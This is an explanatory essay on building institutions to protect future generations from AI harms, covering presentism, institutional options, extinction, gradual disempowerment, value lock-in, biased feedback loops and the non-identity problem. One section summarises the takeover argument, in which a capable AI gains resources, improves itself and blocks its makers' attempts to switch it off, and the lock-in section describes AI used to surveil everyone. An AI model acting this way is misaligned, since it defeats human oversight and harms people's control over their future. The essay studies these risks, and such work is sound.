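# Building institutions now to protect future generations from severe harms of AI

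## What is the argument for building AI institutions now on behalf of future people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, agencies, company rules and international agreements that steer how people develop and use AI. Almost everyone involved in it answers to people alive today. Ministers answer to voters, executives to shareholders and customers, and regulators to the politicians who set their budgets. Yet when a company releases a powerful system, or a parliament decides not to restrict one, the effects may outlast everyone involved in the decision. The people who inherit those effects cannot vote, hold shares or complain when the decision is made. Some philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers conclude that societies need institutions with an explicit duty to future people, and should build them before the worst harms of AI occur.

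"Future generations" means people not yet born, though some writers also include today's children, who cannot vote yet. The legal scholar Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People's Future*, lists other disputes over where the present generation ends, whether a state should consider future people outside its borders, and whether other species count. A severe harm is very large, hard or impossible to reverse, or both. "Institution" covers public offices, regulators, treaty bodies and trusts. An institutional vehicle is the legal form that carries a task over time, such as a commissioner's office or an agency.

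### The argument and where it can fail

The argument has five premises:

1. AI may cause severe harms that reach people not yet born.
2. People alive now owe those people protection.
3. Institutions take time to build, and they work less well if the building starts after the harm.
4. Existing institutions neglect the future.
5. People can design institutions that last and do the job.

Therefore those with the power to build such institutions should start now.

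Düvel and Schmidt (2026), two researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, make a closely related argument with climate change and nuclear waste in mind. They reason that future people will have basic rights, that some long-term problems threaten those rights, and that in some cases only sustained and coherent government action can protect them. If such action is also feasible and proportionate, they say, liberal democracies have an obligation to take it. They are more cautious about institutions, arguing that democracies might have a duty to change theirs and therefore have a duty to support research into which changes would work. The AI version of the argument reaches the stronger conclusion that institutions should be built now, mainly because of its claim about timing.

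Critics can dispute the claim about harm on factual grounds, either by denying that AI will do damage on this scale or by accepting the damage but denying that it will last. Düvel and Schmidt set a fairly low bar for foresight, since they count a bad outcome as foreseeable if it occurs in a plausible scenario, even without an agreed probability. But they reserve the term "long-term problem" for outcomes that appear only or mainly after about twenty years. AI doesn't fit that definition well, because some of its harms are already here and others could arrive well within two decades. Where a harm comes soon, people alive today have their own reasons to prevent it. The appeal to future generations strengthens the case only where the damage is permanent, builds up slowly, or falls mostly on people who come later.

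The best-known philosophical objection to the claim about duty is the non-identity problem. A policy may affect who is born, so the people born under it cannot say it made them worse off. Some also doubt that people who do not yet exist can hold rights. Düvel and Schmidt answer that a duty to respect future people's rights does not depend on knowing who they will be. A reader who accepts this can still ask how much the duty should weigh against the needs of people already alive.

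The dispute over timing is partly about facts and partly about how to decide under uncertainty. Some problems can wait. A government that lets its bridges decay can still repair them later, though this costs more and is less safe. Climate change is different, according to Düvel and Schmidt, because delay can make it impossible to solve. One question is which of these AI resembles. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix 2021), a paper on the design of AI institutions, gives two reasons to think that early choices matter. Institutions are hard to change once they exist, and in a sudden crisis governments tend to use the bodies and laws they already have, because that is quicker than creating new ones. Early AI bodies will therefore "constrain or catalyse" whatever comes later. An essay in TIME described even two decades as little time to build complex global governance. When it was written, the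 AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass human cognitive abilities broadly within five to twenty years.

Stix's first reason is also an argument for caution, because if institutions resist change, a badly designed early one will be hard to fix. The political scientist Thomas Hale, interviewed for FARSIGHT's *How the UN Plans to Govern for Generations to Come*, calls the mismatch between old institutions and present conditions "institutional lag". His example is the United Nations (UN) Security Council, whose veto powers still reflect the world just after 1945. A sceptic can add that waiting has option value, meaning it keeps a choice open until more is known.

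### Presentism and its causes

The premise that existing institutions neglect the future rests on what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called presentism. In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) defined presentism as a bias in the laws in favour of present over future generations and traced it to four sources.

People give more weight to near benefits and dangers than to distant ones, and a government that responds to them does the same. Democratic theory justifies this responsiveness by holding that the people a law affects are its best judges, but people who do not exist yet cannot judge it. Terms of office are short, so even well-meaning politicians look for results they can deliver before they leave, and the press also focuses on the immediate. Finally, older citizens are numerous and politically powerful. Thompson's example is Social Security, the American public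 pension, which places tax obligations on children who are not yet citizens and who cannot expect a proportionate return.

The delay between cause and effect makes all of this worse. Greenhouse gases do most of their damage long after their release, and Düvel and Schmidt suspect that governments would act far more forcefully if the damage came at once. Hale calls this difficulty an "early action paradox", in which prevention has to begin while the effects are still uncertain and voters have "a thousand other things higher on the agenda". Alemanno also points to the influence of organised interests on policymaking, the weakness of international cooperation, and economists' practice of discounting, which values a benefit less the further off it is.

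Another cause, which has little to do with elections, is the weakness of the agencies meant to prevent harm. *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the UN's World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, observed that governments had added environment agencies to the existing structure with narrow mandates and little authority. According to the report, these agencies usually learned of a harmful energy, trade or tax policy long after the decision had in effect been made. An AI body with a duty to future people could likewise end up commenting on systems that a company has already built and a ministry has already bought.

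Private companies don't face elections, but they too have incentives to favor the present. The World Economic Forum's October 2021 article *Why we must consider the intergenerational impacts of AI* identified immediate gain for shareholders and investors as the main value behind many technological innovations. It also criticized regulators for weighing short- and medium-term trade-offs and so tending to react to harm after it has happened.

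Thompson separates presentism from ordinary short-sightedness. A voter who neglects her own old age is being imprudent, and a politician can appeal to her self-interest. That appeal fails when one group makes the sacrifice and people not yet born get the benefit. The distinction matters for AI because much of the public case for AI safety concerns dangers to people now living, which better foresight alone might address. The case for a special institution for future generations must rest instead on harms to people not yet born.

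Thompson sees some good in presentism, because democracies are less inclined than other governments to sacrifice living citizens to somebody's vision of a distant paradise. But he rejects the usual excuses for neglecting future generations. People do care about their grandchildren, though the tie weakens with each generation. Later generations may well be richer (a common expectation about AI), but wealth and knowledge are not reasonable compensation for massive irreversible damage. Thompson treats uncertainty about what future people will want as a reason to protect their ability to decide for themselves, rather than to ignore them altogether.

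The premise does not hold in every case. Governments with short terms and impatient voters began to regulate the emissions behind acid rain in the 1970s and succeeded in reducing the harm. Düvel and Schmidt suggest, in an explanation they admit is partly speculative, that this happened because the remedies were relatively cheap and the damage appeared nearby within a few years. They contrast this with climate change, where the effects are slow and widely dispersed, the whole economy depends on the harmful activity, and powerful companies stand to lose from reform. AI looks like a mixed case, because strong restrictions would cost wealthy companies a great deal, but some of the damage is quick and easy to see. The defensible version of the premise is that existing institutions will tend to miss the slow, diffuse or permanent harms of AI while dealing tolerably with some of the others.

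### Doubts about whether an institution could do the job

One objection to the last premise is that such an institution may be too weak to matter, and another is that it may be strong enough to be undemocratic. Thompson thinks weakness is the more likely failure. Similarly, Stix reports that most of the recent attempts to add a commissioner for future generations to a government failed after a short time.

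The remedies for institutional weakness raise the democratic worry. González-Ricoy (2020), in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, distinguishes insulating devices, which move authority from elected politicians to independent bodies, from constraining devices, which bind politicians to rules they cannot break without serious consequences. Both take some control from current voters and from voters over the next few decades. Düvel and Schmidt call this a problem of generational sovereignty. They consider it a serious objection but deny that it always outweighs the basic rights of later people, so each case has to be weighed separately.

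González-Ricoy (2025) warns in *Democracy and Future Generations* that people who claim to speak for future generations may find it a convenient way to pursue their own agenda, because future people can't contradict them. An AI company that wants lighter rules and a campaigner who wants a ban can both say they are acting for future generations.

### Where the idea came from

Concern for later generations has a long legal history. The UN Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war. The Brundtland commission gave the idea its modern political form in 1987, when it defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It said governments fail at this because "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power". The commission also proposed a Global Risks Assessment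 Programme to identify threats to the survival or well-being of most of humanity and report on them publicly. It wanted a steering group of eminent people to coordinate existing scientific bodies, industry groups and other organisations rather than create a new international institution.

Ten years later, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997). Two of its articles apply almost directly to AI. Under one, present generations should consider the consequences of major projects for later people before carrying them out, and under the other, future generations should keep full freedom of choice over their political, economic and social systems. To put its principles into practice, the declaration relies on promoting them, mainly through education, training and information, and it set up no body to check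 compliance.

National constitutions followed a similar course. Until the 1970s no more than a dozen mentioned future generations, but by 2021, Alemanno reports, 81 out of 196 did, mostly in connection with the environment. He considers the practical effect largely an open question. The gap between promise and practice helps explain why scholars turned to designing institutions. *Institutions for Future Generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016) collects proposals ranging from an ombudsman and a world climate bank to youth quotas and a randomly selected legislative chamber, but none of its chapter titles mentions AI.

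Work connecting AI to the protection of future generations was appearing by 2021. Stix drew on the troubles of commissioners for future generations to argue that a body developing AI policy might need a mandate that runs beyond election cycles. The World Economic Forum article started from harms already visible, such as exam-monitoring software that may repeat old racial biases, and warned that habits of digital surveillance could last for generations. In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a brief from the Stimson Center in Washington, Yusuf (2025) sought to connect the UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations with the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital governance of the same year.

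### Three versions of the claim

People who accept all five premises can still support quite different proposals. In their introductory chapter, *Designing institutions for future generations*, González-Ricoy and Gosseries distinguish specialised bodies that focus on the future from reforms that make ordinary institutions serve it better. Applied to AI, that distinction leads to at least three proposals.

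The most modest option is to extend existing AI bodies, for example by giving a regulator a legal duty to consider people not yet born when it assesses a system. Such a body already has technical staff and some access to companies. The Brundtland commission favoured this approach for the environment because it held that responsibility belongs with the agencies whose policies cause the damage. The weakness is that politicians with short terms would still control the budget.

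A government could instead give its office for future generations power over AI. Wales already has a commissioner for future generations. The office would start with the right purpose, but without technical expertise and early access to decisions, it would end up like the environment agencies of the 1980s.

The most ambitious version of the argument is for creating a new institution, which Stix thinks may be quicker, cheaper and more effective than reworking an old one that resists change. She sketches, among other options, a European AI agency, independent of the European Commission and the member states, that would scan for technological developments and propose new kinds of AI system to add to the law's high-risk category. Its founders could write a long time horizon into its mandate from the start, but they would have no track record to show that it works.

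The five premises support giving somebody the task, with enough power and permanence to carry it out, but they don't establish which of these options is best. One guide to choosing is Düvel and Schmidt's rule that a measure is disproportionate if milder means would protect the same rights. Under that rule, anyone who wants a new AI body has to show that a stronger mandate for an existing one would not be enough to protect those rights.

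## Which harms of AI would reach people not yet born, and do they grow out of today's harms?

A decision about AI this year could prevent someone from being born in 2080, or leave her in a world where humans no longer control anything important. It could help a government or company keep its power or values in place long enough to govern her life. The decision could also do less dramatic harm by leaving her with weakened institutions, a damaged environment, or a low social position that automated decisions about her parents helped to create.

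### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Researchers call the gravest of these harms existential risks, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction and a collapse or tyranny from which people could never recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the damage, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

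*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual account of how AI could cause a decisive catastrophe. It starts with developers who cannot state precisely what they want a system to do. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources, so a capable system will probably tend to do both. If it can also improve itself, its abilities may soon exceed those of its makers. By the time they notice that something is wrong and try to switch it off, it can anticipate and block them. The paper also describes a route through misuse, which does not require such a system. Researchers have already shown that software for designing medicines can propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, and similar help with biology might let a small group obtain a lethal pathogen.

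The case for sudden loss of control is still largely theoretical. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the science for policymakers, found that AI systems could not yet cause this and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the finding offers little reassurance about newer systems.

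In the gradual version no AI system has to seize anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Payment for labour makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so businesses mostly sell to people who live by working. Suppose AI comes to do most of that work more cheaply:

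- Companies that keep humans in charge lose ground to companies that delegate to AI.
- Less money reaches households through wages, and production follows their wishes less closely.
- A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
- The companies that gain spend part of their wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes the next loss of influence harder to resist.

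People might stay comfortable for a long time under such an arrangement while losing the ability to change it. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, and he thinks conflict over AI is likely to change its course well before people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that strikes, boycotts and even votes lose force as the economy and the state come to need people less. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while their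 labour is still needed. Historical evidence can't settle this disagreement, because every past government and employer depended on human beings. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and give no probabilities, and they call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone.

### Lock-in of a regime or a set of values

Lock-in could happen without any AI malfunction, if AI systems do exactly what some group wants and keep doing it for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives, would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends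 this paper as the best extended discussion of lock-in.

Past regimes were much less durable. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost the Second World War. Other regimes changed because a leader died and the successors held different views, because a technology such as the printing press spread new ideas, or because soldiers stopped defending the government. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove or weaken each of these causes.

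To keep its goals, an institution first has to record them. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess how its drafters would have judged cases they never imagined. An AI system could store far more detail, including long discussions of difficult cases with the founders, and later officials could put new cases to it. Copying protects the record against decay. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at the same spot, the chance that a majority are wrong is about three in a million, and it falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Keeping the copies on several continents guards against fires and earthquakes. Calculations can be protected by repeating each part often enough to keep errors rare. A computation of *w* steps then needs a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even for enormous tasks.

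The institution then needs staff who stay loyal to the recorded goals. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AI staff might not if developers solve the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem, but they suspect that enough time and effort would. They argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could forbid more efficient rivals. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

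Even well-aligned AI systems might drift from their original goals as they learn about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting them often from a tested copy and asking fresh copies of the original to judge important decisions. Several copies could receive the same facts in different orders, so that the order doesn't decide the result. An institution that still feared drift could ban whatever might cause it, including new philosophy.

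Finally, the institution has to survive its opponents. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then use AI to do every essential job and to watch everyone else. They estimate that, at 2022 prices, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about ten dollars an hour. They expect the price to fall, so the institution could afford to monitor every person individually. Stored energy would keep the machines running through the dark years after an asteroid strike. They think the main remaining threats would be a stronger alien civilisation and the eventual end of usable resources, and that the institution could plausibly last trillions of years.

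Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about defence against disruption, but less certain that AI staff would stay loyal. They claim only that such a future is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would choose it. They also assume uncontested power, which is a large assumption because states have always had rivals. But a much more modest outcome could still harm future generations badly. A regime that lasted two hundred years would govern the whole lives of several generations, and Finnveden and colleagues note that rulers could begin with a few decades of stability and extend it as their technology improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simple method, in which a regime saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Durability is not harmful in itself, since supporters of democracy could use the same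 methods to protect elections or basic rights.

Values might also settle without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a population of AI users. In the model, people's values can converge on a consensus that serves most or all groups badly, and the values a developer writes into its systems make subcultures less distinct. The effect spreads furthest when it takes hold among people with many connections. If it also anchors society-wide norms, moral change slows for everyone. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and confirming them would require observing real AI users over a long period.

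### Weaker institutions, used-up resources and repeated bias

Future generations could inherit institutions that still exist but no longer work well. Kulveit and colleagues describe one cause, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once employers and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, and the shortage of skilled people then makes the takeover more likely. A court or regulator that went through this would eventually have nobody able to check the AI system it relied on. Surveillance is another cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite research that found AI surveillance in every major region, in democracies as well as autocracies, with legal safeguards lagging behind. The spread of the technology is well documented. The fear that it will permanently weaken the institutions later generations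 inherit is reasonable, but there is much less evidence for it.

Environmental harm has the simplest mechanism. Data centres use materials and energy, some of it from fossil fuels, and the emissions keep warming the climate after the computing is finished. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that societies cannot meet AI's growing energy demand without significantly burdening present and future generations. They illustrate the growth with a thought experiment in which 1.47 billion smartphones each send 60 AI requests per second, or about 88 billion per second in total. That figure assumes that every phone reaches its peak at the same moment, so it is a poor guide to actual use.

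The indirect effects may last longer. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that heavy investment in infrastructure and supply chains makes a harmful course difficult to leave. It also warns of "carbon lock-in", because companies often use AI to make polluting industries more efficient, which keeps them going for longer. One expert it quotes compares this with fracking, which opened up reserves that drillers could not reach before. These physical effects are well established, but AI's share of the damage is harder to measure. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that the technology industry produced 3 to 3.6 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, but that figure covers the whole industry, not AI alone.

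Biased decisions could pass from one generation to the next through the data they produce. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, describes a model that predicts low achievement for students who have had few opportunities to learn. The school gives them fewer resources, they do worse, and their results seem to confirm the prediction. The next model learns from those results. Ahn's example is hypothetical, but the first step has already happened in health care. Brauner and Chan's TIME essay, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describes an American health system that used past spending as a measure of medical need. Because less money had gone to Black patients, the system underestimated how much care they needed. If such a system steers money away from a group, the next set of spending data will make the group look healthier still. The essay also describes how the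 Dutch tax authority, relying on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. That could damage a child's prospects, though a government can stop using such a system, and compensate people, far more easily than it can reverse a lock-in.

The evidence is strongest for the harms that are easiest to reverse. In its summary *International AI safety report 2026*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports growing evidence of real harm from malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects. If these harms lead to permanent ones, the case for protecting future generations rests on evidence as well as theory.

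### Do present harms lead to severe ones?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, that existing AI was a potential "existential risk factor", a term they took from Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it does not threaten humanity's future by itself. War between great powers is the standard example, because it might push governments towards nuclear or biological weapons. Most earlier work on existential risk from AI had assumed AGI, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's proposal did not depend on it.

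One proposed causal chain runs from social media to pandemics. Platforms make money from advertising, so they train recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, to keep people engaged. Anger and agreement both hold attention, so the systems favour emotional posts and posts that match what a user already believes. This polarises opinion, which helps false claims spread. Politicians who answer to a polarised public become less willing to compromise, and laws against serious dangers become harder to pass. Trust in the authorities also falls. When a dangerous virus arrives, fewer people cooperate with quarantine, masks and vaccination, so the disease spreads further than it would in a better-informed society. If the virus is lethal enough, that difference could decide whether civilisation recovers.

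Misinformation and conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gives the middle of this chain some support. The last step remains conjecture. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the whole account as a hypothesis, set most of AI's benefits aside, and estimate no probabilities. AI might speed up vaccine development enough to outweigh the damage it does to trust, which would reduce this risk overall. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry more about rivalry between states than about surveillance, because an AI arms race or a war could worsen five of the six sources of existential risk they examine, though they call such comparisons "speculative at best".

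AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, describes a more political causal chain. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) suggest that human rights violations erode democracy, that eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and that such societies cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, but give no data for the comparison.

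Brauner and Chan draw a simpler connection, arguing that present and future harms have the same causes, whether or not one leads to the other. Developers don't know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems before testing them properly. These conditions contributed to the American and Dutch cases and would be far more dangerous with systems that could evade their developers' control. This version of the link is the most useful for designing institutions, because independent audits and limits on hasty deployment would help with both kinds of harm even if the longer causal chains turn out to be wrong. The overlap is only partial, though, and an office that examined only welfare and hiring software could miss a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

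Present harms could also make severe ones less likely, by provoking the resistance that Jedlička expects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Visible damage now may therefore win more support for controls on AI than warnings about distant harms do, though it would help less against a harm that gave no warning.

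### Does talk of distant risks distract from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch accepts that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks. Loi and colleagues object that speculative catastrophes overshadow harms that governments could address today. They partly blame a style of calculation in which a policy with a 1 per cent chance of saving a trillion future lives has an expected value of ten billion lives, more than the present population of the world. Almost no benefit to living people can compete with that, even though the 1 per cent may be a guess. They add that the focus on speculative catastrophes suits AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible because they study superintelligence, while avoiding accountability for what their products do now.

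The objection contains separate claims about investment, public concern, research money and lawmakers. Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings of catastrophe caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the investment and the concern. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which Loi and colleagues list as an influential organisation in AI policy, so critics may want a more independent assessment.

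Public concern is the part that researchers have tested best. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

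Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The later studies also asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

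The alarming headlines did affect people. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted readers, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential-risk headlines | Study | Change against control | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
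| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The only sign of distraction is the drop in perceived impact in May, which narrowly misses that threshold and did not recur in the larger June study. In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Emma Hoes concluded only that a debate about the distant future need not make people less watchful about today's harms.

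The experiments measured opinions after a single exposure to a few headlines, so they can't rule out an effect from years of coverage. They are also limited evidence about funding and legislation, because a participant can rate every risk as high, whereas a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two problems and a parliament has limited time to debate. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, but this figure doesn't show whether the donors would otherwise have funded work on discrimination or privacy.

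Similarly, the evidence about lawmakers doesn't show that concern about existential risk distracted them from present harms. According to Loi and colleagues, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of "Insight Forums" in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that people concerned with existential risk had access to an important legislator. Showing distraction would require comparing the time and bills that senators devoted to present harms before and after that access began, and accounting for the release of ChatGPT in the same period.

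## Do people alive now owe this protection to people who do not yet exist?

Showing that people alive now have a duty to protect later generations from AI takes a moral argument as well as evidence that AI could harm them. For decades, philosophers have worked on what people owe to future generations, usually with climate change or natural resources in mind. Their arguments apply to AI with little adjustment, but they differ on what people alive now should protect, and some give no reason to think human extinction is worse than the deaths it causes.

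### Where a duty might come from

One argument is that pain will hurt as much in 2200 as it does today, so anyone who cares impartially about people's welfare should care about the welfare of future people too. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often add that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. If those lives would be good, they argue, it would be an overwhelming moral loss for them never to exist. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this premise is too demanding for democratic politics. A government that accepted it would have reason to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. It might cut medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents live permanently apart from everyone else, and most voters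 would soon stop supporting it.

The American political philosopher John Rawls asked for much less. *Intergenerational Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. They would choose a rate of saving that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Henry Shue, writing for the Carnegie Council in 2019, described the idea as "a kind of intergenerational Golden Rule". Rawls wanted each generation to save for a society with just institutions that can last, rather than for the greatest possible wealth. While a society is building these institutions, each generation must save something for the next. Once they are secure, justice requires no further accumulation, though each generation should still pass on at least the equivalent of what it received.

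Rawls's principle suits AI rather well. A locked-in dictatorship, or an economy that no longer responds to people, would destroy what he thought each generation must preserve, even if it were rich. The principle also leaves people free to enjoy AI's benefits and doesn't require them to maximise anything.

A third approach appeals to rights. The philosopher Richard De George objected that future generations cannot have rights now because they do not exist now. But people alive now can have a duty not to violate rights that others will have later. Someone who plants a bomb with a 150-year timer will violate its victims' right to life when it explodes, even though none of them is alive when the timer is set. Christoph Herrler applies this reasoning to human rights. According to the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), he argues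 that future people are as entitled as anyone to a minimum standard of living that includes food, water and a safe environment.

Düvel and Schmidt offer two further arguments for respecting these rights. First, if people have a right to found a family, that right is worth little unless their children will have basic rights too. Those children will also have a right to found families, so the obligation extends from each generation to the next without end. Second, on many liberal theories, a policy is legitimate only if every reasonable person it affects could accept it, and nobody could expect future people to accept the violation of their basic rights.

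The argument from families is easier to challenge, because someone could reply that each generation need only equip the next to look after its own children. That reply fails if the harm is irreversible, because the next generation could not repair it.

A duty based on the basic rights of future people is strong but narrow. Düvel and Schmidt hold that many living people may have to accept considerable economic losses to protect the basic rights of a smaller number of future people. They exclude problems such as declining scientific literacy, which may take decades to fix but doesn't necessarily threaten a basic right. A gradual loss of human skill to AI would fall outside the duty for the same reason, unless it went so far that courts or hospitals stopped working.

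Stewardship accounts for some duties that rights do not. People alive today inherited languages, sciences, legal systems and landscapes from earlier generations, and many of their projects make sense only if others continue them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers infer from this a duty not to destroy such things wilfully. The living owe this duty to their predecessors and to one another, although future people benefit from it. The Māori concept of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, rests on the related idea of a genealogy that connects past, present and future beings.

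Stewardship gives little guidance about what to keep, since every generation also inherits injustices that it ought to end. A ban on wilful destruction is too weak for AI, because companies and governments are more likely to cause harm through carelessness or haste than on purpose. To be useful here, the duty would have to cover recklessness as well.

### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit's analysis of the non-identity problem, which still frames the debate, starts from the fact that any person's existence depends on many accidents. The European Commission estimated that Erasmus, the European student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely never have existed if their parents had stayed at home. A policy on AI would change careers, cities and daily routines far more widely.

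Parfit's own example is a community that decides to use up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for about two centuries and much worse afterwards. Suppose that a government makes a similar choice about AI, allowing reckless deployment that enriches the next few generations and impoverishes the later ones. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The policy affects whom people meet and when they conceive children.
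2. A child conceived from a different egg and sperm would be a different person.
3. So the people who live under the later, worse conditions would almost certainly never have existed under a careful policy.
4. Their lives are hard but still worth living.
5. The reckless policy has therefore not made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
6. A choice is wrong only if it is bad for somebody.
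7. If nobody else suffers from it, the reckless policy is not wrong.

Most philosophers think the conclusion is false and look for the faulty premise. A few accept the conclusion. David Boonin suggests that people resist it because low welfare nearly always means someone has been made worse off, and they forget that this case is an exception. But *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people who have the exception clearly in mind still think the community acted wrongly.

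The argument also has its full force only against duties to people born much later. David Heyd, who accepts a version of its conclusion, considers a person who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if burying it changes which child she has, a neighbour's child can still step on the glass. Similarly, AI harms within the next few decades would affect many people who are already alive or whose births did not depend on AI policy.

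Parfit himself gave up the sixth premise. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same handicap in the same number of births. One treats foetuses during pregnancy, and the other advises women to delay conception for two months, so that a different, healthier child is born. He thought it made no moral difference which programme a government cancelled, although cancelling the second would leave no particular child worse off.

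If Parfit is right, what matters is how well people's lives go, whoever they turn out to be. Taken to its limit, this idea leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. A more modest principle, that the better-off of two possible populations should be the one to exist, avoids this conclusion by applying only when both are the same size. In that case, it is enough to condemn the reckless AI policy.

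Other philosophers keep the sixth premise and change the meaning of harm. On the usual view, an act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On the threshold view, an act also harms her if it brings her into existence below a level of wellbeing that everyone ought to have. She can then have a complaint even though she would otherwise never have existed. Seana Shiffrin supports a related idea with the example of someone struck by a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift. The blow harms him even if the gold more than makes up for it.

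This approach depends on where the threshold lies, and there is no agreed answer. A threshold can also miss obvious harms. For example, stealing a rich man's second car does not push him below any sensible minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice suggests counting an act as harmful if it meets either the threshold test or the usual one, so the theft would still count as harmful.

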